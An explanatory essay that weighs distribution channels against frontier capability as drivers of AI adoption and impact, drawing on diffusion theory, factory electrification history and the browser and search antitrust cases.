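# Distribution channels and frontier capability as drivers of AI's real-world impact

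## Capability, distribution and impact

Artificial intelligence (AI) changes a society when people and organisations use it. The size of the change depends partly on frontier capability, which is what the best existing models can do, whether or not the public can use them. It also depends on distribution, the routes by which AI reaches people, such as a phone's operating system, an office suite, a search engine or an app store. Both have advanced quickly since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who study AI's effects disagree about which of them determines how fast society changes.

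Suppose one company has a model that can do work that would take a skilled engineer a day, and a few thousand people use it. A second company has a weaker model, good for drafting a message or answering a simple question, and puts it behind a button in an app that a billion people open every day. The first model would score higher on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. But benchmarks don't measure which model does more to change how people work, learn or get their news. That depends on how many of the billion press the button, how often and for what, and on whether the few thousand use their model for work that affects many other people.

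### From invention to diffusion

Scholars of technology usually distinguish between developing a technology and spreading it. The online law journal Jotwell gives an example with three stages in a review of work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Building the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In his talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and pairs each stage with its own kind of measurement.

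| Stage | What it produces | Narayanan's example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool |
| Early adoption | First users | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Changed habits, organisations and rules | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

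A benchmark score measures the first stage and is weak evidence about the later ones. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam, which AI can pass even though lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Distribution channels operate at a later stage, when a finished product reaches its first users. Adaptation comes last and can take decades, as it did when factories electrified. Later stages also influence earlier ones because developers learn from use what to fix. Narayanan cites self-driving cars, where this feedback loop ran for decades.

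### Access, adoption and intensity

Access means having a tool available, adoption means using it at all, and intensity is how much people use it. People arguing about the speed of AI often confuse these. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can add a capability overnight to a product with hundreds of millions of users, and nearly all of them may ignore it. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models were released, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use then rose sharply with GPT-5, which chose between models automatically. The rise seems to come from removing a small inconvenience, but GPT-5 was also a new model, which could itself have increased use.

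The most widely quoted worldwide figures measure adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share of the world's working-age population using AI at 17.8%, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier, and the US share at 31.3%. The next edition put these shares at 18.8% and 33.0%, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026). Someone who occasionally tries a chatbot counts the same in these totals as a programmer who runs one all day. The numbers also vary with the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its country estimates as based largely on anonymised data from Windows users, adjusted for computer ownership and mobile use, while Narayanan's earlier slides already cited 40% of US adults.

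Organisations can use AI more intensively even when adoption does not grow. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's own records to study ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to organisations. The amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already signed up by June 2025 it rose nearly fourfold, so about half of the growth came from existing customers. Longer answers would raise the amount of text even if nobody asked more questions. Higher adoption can also go with less intensive use. Larger US public companies were more likely to adopt the product, but used it less per employee once they had it.

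Economic history gives a stronger reason to keep the terms apart. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) traces the spread of technologies across countries over two centuries. Adoption lags, the delays between a technology's invention and its use in a given place, converged between rich and poor countries. But intensity of use diverged, and that accounts for the widening of incomes in the twentieth century. Measuring only whether countries had a technology would have missed this divergence.

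### Four terms that multiply

Put together, these distinctions give a simple identity:

Impact = people with access × share who use it × uses per user × effect per use

All the terms refer to the same period, say a month, and the effect per use is the average difference from what the user would have done without the tool. The equation is true by definition, so it serves as a checklist rather than as evidence. Anyone who claims a large impact from a user count alone has left out two of the four numbers. Public health has a shorter version, in which an impact score is reach times effectiveness. *Operational demonstration and process evaluation of non-pneumatic anti-shock garment (NASG) introduction* applied it to a compression suit for women with severe bleeding around childbirth in Zambia. There, 88% of participating facilities used the garment and 97% of uses were clinically appropriate,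 for a score of about 0.85.

Distribution first affects who has access to an AI tool. It also affects how much effort it takes to find, pay for and open the tool. When that effort falls, a larger share of people use the tool, and they use it more often. Capability affects how much each use helps. A better model saves more time, makes fewer errors or does tasks the old one could not. This also raises the share of people who use the tool, because people return to tools that help them. A rise in that share could therefore come from either distribution or capability.

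Some round numbers, purely illustrative, show how the terms trade off.

| | Stronger model, narrow channel | Weaker model, wide channel |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Share who use it | 50% | 10% |
| Uses per user per month | 20 | 10 |
| Time saved per use | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total saved per month | 50 million hours | 50 million hours |

The weaker model's hundredfold advantage in access outweighs its tenfold disadvantage per use. If its owner doubles the share of users to 20% by switching the feature on for everyone, the total doubles to 100 million hours. If the owner instead puts the stronger model into the wide channel and nothing else changes, the total rises to 500 million. That last figure is surely too high, because people tend to ask short questions in a messaging app, and no model can save half an hour on a two-minute task. The channel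 partly determines which tasks people give a model, so the terms are not independent.

Two of the terms also have limits. Access cannot exceed the world's population, and the share of people with access who use the model cannot exceed 100%, so the weaker model in the table could gain at most tenfold from wider use among those who already have it. Uses per user and effect per use have no such limit, particularly now that one person can start hundreds of tasks using AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. This favours capability over a long enough period, but it may not over a year or two, since a software update can reach a billion phones faster than anyone can train a model that is ten times more useful.

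The effect per use is the hardest term to estimate. Narayanan makes a rough attempt in *AI as Normal Technology*, noting that 40% of US adults use generative AI but citing an estimate that it assists only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He derives a labour productivity gain of 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies an assumed gain of about 25% per assisted hour. The inputs are now old, but the calculation illustrates why headline adoption figures can be a poor guide to economic effect. Users' own estimates of their gains are not a safe substitute for measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, warns that people's sense of AI's usefulness may not reliably track its economic effect.

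### The S-shaped curve

The identity describes one moment. Over time, adoption of a new technology usually starts slowly, speeds up until about the halfway point and then levels off. The standard formula for this S-shape is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of the population using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share at which growth stops. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The slope b sets the speed. With b = 1 per year, adoption takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and with b = 0.5 it takes eight.

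The classic application is to hybrid corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across US states and farming districts, which reduced the differences between places to an origin, a slope and a ceiling. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, then explained why each one varied. The origin was the year in which hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn acreage. It ranged from 1936 in some parts of Iowa to after 1948 in some parts of Alabama and Georgia, largely because seed producers entered the densest markets first. The slope depended on profit. Hybrids raised yields by some 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so they added more bushels on land that already yielded well, and farmers there switched faster. Profit also explained the ceiling, which was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but 30 to 60% in the western parts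 of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids were not profitable on the poorer land.

For AI, distribution mainly makes adoption start earlier and, by lowering friction, also speeds it up. Capability speeds up adoption and raises its ceiling, much as Griliches expected better hybrids to do. The two are harder to separate in the corn case because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality, so southern farmers were waiting for seed that worked in their fields as well as for someone to sell it to them. Griliches also measured acreage, which combines the number of farmers with how much each one planted. A count of AI users is closer to a count of farmers who had tried the seed, and almost none of those farmers put all their corn land into hybrids on the first try.

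Well before its midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so forecasters can't tell from early data whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far off. Microsoft's worldwide share rose by 1.5 points in the first quarter of 2026 and by about 1 point in the second, which could be the start of a slowdown or just noise. The United Arab Emirates, at the top of the ranking, stood at 70.1% in both quarters. It may have reached a ceiling, but two readings are limited evidence.

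### Broad and concentrated impact

The identity adds up effects as if they were all of one kind, but for many purposes they are not. Broad impact, such as a change in office habits, in how a country reads the news or in how its children do homework, requires many users. It depends mostly on how many people have access to a model and what share of them use it, so a model that stays inside a laboratory has no broad impact.

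Concentrated impact comes from a small number of users. One group with a strong enough model might find a serious flaw in widely used software, prove a theorem, identify a drug candidate or speed up the development of the next model. A few such uses can have a greater total effect than a billion minor ones, which an average over all uses would hide. Distribution still matters in these cases, but often the result has to spread rather than the model. A theorem only has to be published, a software fix goes out through ordinary updates, and a drug still has to go through trials and manufacturing. AI research differs from the other examples because it produces more capability, which can then improve every other use.

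Findings about one kind of impact are weak evidence about the other. A restricted model could be harmful even if most workplaces make little use of AI, and an impressive result in mathematics does not mean that offices are about to change.

### The two positions

On the capability view, model quality is the binding constraint, the factor whose improvement would now do most to speed up an effect. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) called diffusion "cope", an excuse for what models cannot yet do. Patel argued that employers pay people more than $50 trillion in wages despite the trouble of hiring them, so software that could do the same work and read a company's files in minutes should spread easily.

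According to the distribution view, how fast AI changes society depends on how quickly it appears in products people already use and how quickly they learn to use it, so a better model does little for people who never use it. Much of the reasoning comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that a long causal chain connects capability to impact, and that many of the limits along it lie outside the model, where technical progress cannot remove them.

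The best-known people in each camp do not fit it perfectly. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and expects very fast progress, told Patel that diffusion is real. He described one fast exponential for capability and a second, downstream of it, for adoption. He said large enterprises adopt many months later than start-ups because of legal review, security checks and account set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, since learning and reorganisation still take time. If they are right, even an excellent distribution channel removes only the first obstacle to diffusion.

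Slow uptake alone cannot settle the matter. Patel would attribute it to weak models, but on the slow-diffusion view set out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, it would result from regulatory approval, liability and organisational change, which cause delay at any level of capability. Cases in which only one factor changes are more informative. The evidence favours capability if use and measured results both jump when a better model arrives in an unchanged product, or if a standalone product that users must seek out outgrows a weaker rival that comes with their software. It favours distribution if use jumps and stays up when the same model is moved to a more prominent place, provided the extra use also changes what people get done. Chatterji and colleagues found something close to the first pattern. In early 2026, use accelerated at the same time among firms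 that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise at different dates, so growing familiarity with the tool is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better model could have caused the acceleration, but so could a new feature or a change in the product's design, and companies tend to ship these together.

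## Factory electrification and the delay between invention and effect

Electric motors probably began driving machinery in American factories in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time could not explain why companies had bought so many computers without a visible gain in national productivity. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity, and that the gains came only after factories had reorganised around it. Writers who expect AI to spread slowly now apply the same argument to AI. Electricity is a useful test case because it had its own distribution channel, the power network, so historians can compare when power reached factories with when those factories became more productive.

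### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-driven factory, one engine usually drove all the machines by turning iron or steel line shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there down to the machines. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or moved a belt onto a driving pulley. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how owners had to place machines in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work then had to travel back and forth across the floor. A broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. All the shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

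The earliest electric factories replaced only the engine. In 1895, an engineering professor visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, that got its power by wire from a dam upriver. Motors in the basement, one of which drove 1,200 looms, sat near the engines they had replaced. They turned the same shafts as before, so nothing on the factory floor had to change.

During the 1890s some factory owners began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. This let them shut down one department while another worked late, and build workshops in wings that were hard to reach with a central shaft. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

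"Unit drive" gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its machine's heaviest load, but it let owners arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them. They could also run cranes through the space where belts had hung, light the floor properly, control speeds more precisely and add machines without stopping the others. Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and said that output often rose by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers were early enthusiasts and Crocker championed electric drive, so the typical gain was probably smaller, though still far more than any factory could save on coal.

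Devine gives the following figures for US manufacturing, with both productivity indexes set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors' share of factory power rose about as much in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose by 12% in the 1910s and by 72% in the 1920s. A likely reason is that factories changed how they used the motors. Group drive was still a major system through the First World War, and unit drive became the most common one only in the 1920s. Nobody collected statistics on which system factories used, so Devine infers this timing from engineering debates, machine design and the growth of electric utilities. The motors' share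 of power, the obvious measure of adoption, does not show this change.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find a break in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to a common cause rather than a few chance inventions.

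### Three causes of delay

Part of the delay came from the supply of power. Early utilities were small and their electricity was expensive in large quantities, so many factories that wanted motors had to build their own generators. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity still ran on electricity made on site, but by 1919, 57% ran on electricity bought from utilities. David and Wright conclude that factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms.

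Supply also affected where factories electrified. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used reports that individual factories sent to North Carolina's labour department between 1905 and 1926. Outside textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those over 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. Large parts of the state lay far from any transmission line, so factories there could not have bought power from a utility.

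Existing plant was a separate obstacle. An owner with a working steam engine had already paid for it, so switching saved money only if the full cost of electricity was lower than the cost of running the engine. David and Wright attribute most of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this. Damron's evidence on cotton mills fits their explanation. Mills that ran on water, which cost almost nothing once the wheel was in place, were less likely to switch than mills that burned coal. New mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915, while many older ones kept their steam engines. Of 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of these had taken over an existing factory and five were in towns with no electrified mill, so existing plant and poor electricity supply may still have discouraged adoption. Corporations were much more likely than individual owners to have electricity,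 mostly because they had more capital.

Even a factory with power and money had to redesign its work to gain much from electricity. Damron finds that cotton mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10%, and TFP by about 9%, relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than unelectrified mills, while those that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The second comparison is between different mills rather than the same mill before and after, so better-run mills may simply have been more likely to electrify fully. The pattern still fits Devine's account, in which the gains came from rearranging the factory.

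Machine makers also had to adapt. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had modified 30% of their range for unit drive, but an engineer complained that only a complete redesign would be enough. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Atkeson and Kehoe, in *The Transition to a New Economy after the Second Industrial Revolution*, add that plants kept learning about the technology after adopting it. If so, a factory's gains in its first year with motors would be a poor guide to its eventual gains.

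Of the three causes, only the supply of power is a matter of distribution. A factory connected to the grid still had a useful steam engine that was already paid for, and its machines still had to be rearranged. Some utilities tried to help with these other problems. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and install them free of charge, with engineers to work out how best to use them. Distributors can do a lot to speed up adaptation in this way, but the work takes skilled people at each site, which makes it much harder to scale than running a wire.

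### Lags across countries and the productivity J-curve

Factory electrification was slow, but average adoption lags are a poor basis for judging whether it was unusually slow. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with wide variation and shorter lags for newer technologies. An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country. American factories had motors almost at once, so most of the forty-odd years between the first factory motors and the boom of the 1920s came after arrival. An estimate of adoption lags would largely leave out that delay.

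Comin and Mestieri found that countries became more alike in how soon they adopted new technologies, but less alike in how intensively they used them. In the nineteenth century, differences in adoption lags explained a significant part of the growing income gap between countries. By the twentieth, a poor country might get electricity only a little later than a rich one and still use far less of it. If AI follows the same pattern, a messaging app could bring a chatbot to every country in the same month and still leave most of the gap in AI's economic effects. Whether it will is uncertain, because low use of electricity also reflected the cost of power stations, machines and appliances, and a chatbot on a phone needs fewer of these.

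Some of the delay may also be an artefact of the statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that to use a general-purpose technology well, firms have to invest in new procedures, training and experiments with how to organise the work, which national accounts mostly fail to record. Statisticians count a machine as investment when a firm buys it. If staff then spend a year working out how to use it, their hours are counted as an input, but what they learned is not counted as an output.

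If a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year and ten of them are reassigned to redesign the work, output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. But the firm has also produced a better way of working, which may be worth at least the missing ten units. Later, all 100 employees use the new method and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% above where it started, but part of that gain is a return on an investment that nobody recorded. Plotted over time, the dip and later rise look like a J.

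In terms of growth rates, the relationship is roughly:

Measured productivity growth ≈ true growth − i × g(I) + u × g(U)

Here, I is the unrecorded investment made each year and U is the stock of know-how it builds. Their growth rates are g(I) and g(U). The value of the investment and the income from the stock, as shares of measured output, are i and u. Early on, investment grows quickly while the stock is still small, so official figures understate productivity growth. Once investment levels off and firms draw on the stock, the figures overstate that growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computer hardware and software and estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

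Flat productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that firms are getting nothing from AI. They are also weak evidence of a coming boom, since a useless technology would also produce a dip, but without the later rise. Distinguishing these possibilities would require measuring the hidden investment directly, for example by recording the hours staff spend rebuilding their work around AI, and then checking whether firms that spent more hours later do better.

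### Criticisms of David's account

The most direct challenge concerns the delay itself. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used data on US counties from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that needed a lot of energy with those that needed little, in places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. Labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher where electricity should have helped most, and organisational changes followed soon after. If that is right, redesigning factories did not have to take decades, and getting power to them sooner would have achieved more than David's account suggests. The two accounts may be compatible, because a county's figures include newly built factories, which had no old plant to replace. A county could therefore gain quickly even if its older factories did not.

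Other critics doubt that electricity caused most of the boom. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, rebuilt the US productivity estimates for 1899 to 1941. They credit more of the growth to better-educated workers, which lowers estimated TFP growth in the private economy from 1.7% a year to 1.3%. They find that gains came from many industries, including construction and food, and they reject David's suggestion that spillovers from electricity drove growth across the economy. Electricity was still important. According to Damron, growth-accounting studies, including David's, credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

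David later argued, with Wright, that the boom also depended on the end of mass immigration from Europe, caused first by the war and then by new laws. By the early 1920s, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers, just as electrified factories were making reliable, adaptable workers more valuable.

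Evidence from other countries is mixed. David and Wright report that British factories had electrified about as fully as American ones by the end of the 1930s, yet British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. That was faster than the 0.6% annual rate before 1914, but far below the American rate of the 1920s. They suggest that managers' experience and schooling help explain the gap. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that labour productivity accelerated as electricity spread in the United States, Britain and Japan, but not in Germany. Ristuccia and Solomou later added France to the comparison and concluded that electric power gave no general boost to productivity, and that the gains varied widely between countries and industries.

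Their earlier paper also disputes the timing, placing most of the lasting US acceleration between 1906 and 1924 and treating part of the 1920s boom as a business-cycle upswing. David and Wright had already rejected a purely cyclical explanation because trend growth in labour productivity jumped from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29. A decade is a short period for estimating a trend, so this disagreement is hard to resolve.

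Measuring the delay from 1883 is also problematic. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. The simpler and cheaper alternating-current motor went on sale only in 1892, and the steam turbines that made utility power cheap became the dominant type of generator around 1917. Factory owners therefore spent part of the delay waiting for better technology. A supporter of the capability view could fairly say that the motor of 1883 had little effect because it was not yet good enough.

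### How far the analogy applies to AI

David and Wright warned in 1999 against predicting the future of computers from the history of electricity. Even if two adoption curves look alike, their causes may differ, and the later path depends on decisions nobody has made yet. The same applies to AI, so it seems more useful to compare the causes of delay one by one than to assume that electricity's forty-year delay will repeat.

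The analogy with electrification is weakest on supply. Software needs no new wiring in the office, and ChatGPT reached users far faster than motors reached factories. In a 2026 essay, the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that the latest models are already so widely available that access no longer holds companies back. It argues that companies instead need time to learn how to redesign work around the models. The essay draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it, rather than by inventing it first.

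Existing plant is less of an obstacle to adopting AI than it was to electrifying a mill, because a firm can use AI without replacing its building. The firm may still have to sort out its old databases, though this usually costs less than replacing a five-storey factory full of drive shafts. O'Reilly, for example, reports that its employees' AI tools were hard to reuse because the work crossed departments that could not see each other's data.

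The main dispute is about redesign. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help with it by reading a company's procedures, proposing new ones and writing the software that connects its systems. This could shorten the slowest part of the process, and redesign gets easier as models improve. But part of the work is getting people to agree. O'Reilly points out that an employee who shares a method that automates half of her job may be acting against her own interest. A more capable model does not remove that conflict and may well make it worse.

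The analogy also depends on what AI replaces. Swapping a steam engine for a motor achieved little because it saved on fuel, which was a tiny share of costs; large gains required redesigning the factory. Wages are a far larger cost, so an AI system that could take over whole jobs might pay for itself in an otherwise unchanged organisation, much as Patel argues. A system that only speeds up some tasks within a job looks more like the motor, because the time it saves may be lost waiting for the next person in the chain. Which case applies depends largely on AI's capability, so better models could make the electrical precedent less relevant.

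New firms may also matter more than old ones. The new mills in Damron's study used electricity while their older competitors still ran on steam, and founding a software company takes less time and money than building a cotton mill. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) argued that nobody had yet invented an organisation that fully harnesses AI. By 2026 the security company Trail of Bits was describing how it had made itself "AI native", with shared tools, written rules and regular sprints in which staff try out new releases. One firm's account of itself is weak evidence about productivity, but it suggests that experiments in redesign began within a few years of ChatGPT's launch. If such firms do much better than their rivals, AI could change an industry through the growth of new companies before most old ones have finished reorganising.

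## What bundling and defaults did for browsers, search and workplace chat

Antitrust cases over web browsers, search engines and workplace chat offer evidence of how much a distribution channel helps one product against a rival, because they gave courts and economists a reason to measure the value of bundling and default placement. The history of factory electrification cannot show this, because electric power was much the same whoever supplied it.

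### How a channel wins users

In the 1990s a browser maker could sell its product in shops, mail free disks, offer downloads, or persuade PC makers and internet providers to include it. The trial court in *United States v. Microsoft* compared these routes in its 1999 findings of fact, in a chapter posted by the US Department of Justice as *Excluding Navigator from Important Distribution Channels* (2006). People used fewer than 2% of mass-mailed disks as intended. A pre-installed browser took no effort, and Microsoft relied on studies showing that people strongly tended to use whichever browser was most readily available. Pre-installation also discouraged PC makers from adding a rival, because a second browser meant more testing and more calls from confused customers.

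A default is the option a user gets without choosing. Someone who types a query into a browser's address bar uses the browser's default search engine without first visiting a search engine's website.

Bundling also changes the price. Suppose an employer already pays for an office suite that includes a chat tool. The bundled tool adds nothing to the bill, so the employer gains from buying a rival only if:

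Value of the rival − value of the bundled tool > price of the rival

If a rival costs $8 per employee per month and is worth only $5 more than a tool bundled at no extra charge, it loses, even though it would win easily if both tools had the same price.

Users who would prefer another product may stay with the default because switching takes effort, because they never think about it, or because they don't know what the alternatives are like. In *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011) tried to separate these causes by comparing what people said about their browser with what they actually had. They concluded that the effort of finding out about new versions mattered far more than the effort of downloading them. The paper is a preliminary draft about upgrades within one brand, so it is only suggestive about choices between brands. The distinction matters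 for policy because a menu of options helps people who find switching a nuisance but does little for those who wrongly believe the alternatives are bad.

### Internet Explorer and Netscape

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994, and three quarters of internet users had adopted it within four months, according to *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026). From July 1995, Microsoft included its own browser, Internet Explorer, in the copies of Windows 95 it licensed to PC makers, and barred them from removing it. The figures below come from another chapter of the court's findings, *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (US Department of Justice, 2006).

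| Date | Navigator | Explorer | Measure | Explorer's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80% | about 5% | Estimates Microsoft used | Early versions, clearly behind |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | Advertisements displayed | Version 3.0 (August 1996), close to Navigator |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Estimates Microsoft used | Version 4.0 (September 1997), the first to win many reviews |
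| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | Advertisements displayed | Roughly equal |

Explorer's share was still about 5% after six months in Windows, but most people were still using older PCs, so that was too early for a fair test of bundling. Microsoft's Channel Bar, a strip of links to selected websites, is a better example of a channel failing to help a weak product. In autumn 1997 Microsoft made it appear on the Windows desktop by default and forbade PC makers to turn it off. Microsoft's executives thought websites would pay up to $10 million a year for a place on it, but users showed little interest.

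The court thought Explorer would probably not have gained as it did if Microsoft had not improved it. By late 1996 the average user could see no significant difference between Explorer and Navigator. But Explorer's rise sped up after the release of version 3.0, which only approached Navigator's quality, and months before version 4.0 began to win reviews. Explorer apparently had to be about as good as Navigator but did not need to be better. Even in February 1998, an internal Microsoft presentation said that many customers saw the two as "parity products; no strong reason to switch".

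The best evidence that distribution mattered comes from comparing internet providers. Between January 1997 and August 1998, Explorer's share rose from about 20% to about 30% among subscribers to providers that were free to promote any browser. It rose from 22% to 87% among subscribers to AOL and CompuServe, which had accepted the tightest restrictions in exchange for favours from Microsoft. Both groups could get the same versions of Explorer, so better software cannot by itself explain the difference. AOL's customers may have been less technical and less willing to download Navigator, in which case the restrictions would have had less effect elsewhere. The ten-point rise at unrestricted providers includes the effect of having Explorer on new Windows PCs, so pre-installation and better quality together raised Explorer's share much less there than AOL's default did among its subscribers.

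Microsoft also benefited from the growth of the web. Among people who started browsing in the second half of 1997, Explorer had a 57% share and Navigator had 39%. As new users come to outnumber existing ones, a browser's overall share moves towards its share of new users, so Microsoft could overtake Netscape without persuading many Navigator users to switch.

In a statistical comparison, Bresnahan and Yin's *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice* (2010) found that distribution with new PCs had a larger effect than technical improvement, both on how quickly people moved to new browser versions and on which brand they used. In an interview reposted as *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), Yin said that distribution was twice as important as technical progress for the spread of browsers. Bresnahan and Yin measured technical progress by the release of new versions, a crude measure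 because some releases improve a product far more than others.

Internet Explorer's quality and distribution improved together and reinforced each other, so it is hard to divide the credit for its growth precisely. Version 3.0 arrived in the same month as an edition of Windows 95 that bound the browser more tightly to the operating system. Internet providers would probably have refused a browser that was clearly worse, so improving Explorer also widened its distribution. As more people used Explorer, web developers had more reason to make their sites work well with it.

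Microsoft argued that integration had produced better technology and lower prices, and that Netscape had boasted to AOL of virtually unlimited distribution. Its economic witness, Richard Schmalensee, cited a survey in which Navigator's share stayed at about 55% from the first to the third quarter of 1997 while Explorer took users from smaller browsers. The court gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

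*Lessons from the Microsoft Case* (Schmalensee, 2002) describes the court rulings that followed. In April 2000 the trial court held that Microsoft had illegally tied Explorer to Windows, tried to monopolise the browser market and acted illegally to protect its monopoly in operating systems. It rejected the charge that Microsoft had prevented Netscape from distributing its browser. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding on operating systems but found fewer of Microsoft's acts illegal. It dismissed the claim about the browser market and ruled that the trial court had applied the wrong standard to tying. The government then dropped the tying claim, so the case never settled whether including a browser in Windows was an illegal tie.

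Google launched Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Explorer in about 2012, although new Windows PCs still came with Explorer. Chan and colleagues credit Chrome's speed and its suitability for modern web applications. *The rise of Chrome*, a study of the browser's technical quality, suggests a mix of technical and marketing reasons. Google could also advertise Chrome on its own search page. Bundling with Windows had protected Explorer for over a decade, but it did not stop a noticeably better browser whose owner also had a large audience.

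### Google Search and the Bing experiment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, and in 2025 he ordered remedies. Covington's *DC District Court Finds Google Monopolized Markets for Online Search* (2024) explains that Google became the default search engine on most US computers and phones by sharing revenue with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* says some contracts barred these partners from pre-installing or promoting rivals. A summary on JD Supra reports that the exclusive contracts closed off half of the general search market.

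Google handled nearly 90% of US searches in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing handled 6%. Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC* attributes Google's dominance partly to the contracts and partly to its investment in innovation, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) used a field experiment to investigate this.

The researchers recruited 2,354 US desktop users through an online survey panel in March and April 2024. Each installed a browser extension that recorded which search engines they used, from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The analysis covers the 1,461 people who met the study's criteria and stayed to the end. Of these, 1,396 had been using Google, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four main groups.

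| Group | Treatment | People | Bing's share during payment | Bing's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw how to change their bookmarks | 52 | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Chose a default search engine, with help to set it | 149 | No payment | 2.5% after two months |
| Paid trial | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 1,059 | 31%, 64% and 74% | 22% after two months |
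| Changed default | Got an offer of $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later prompt to choose | 136 | 73% | About 40% after four weeks |

The shares include people who turned down the money. The paid-trial shares exclude people who took part in a separate test of Bing's quality.

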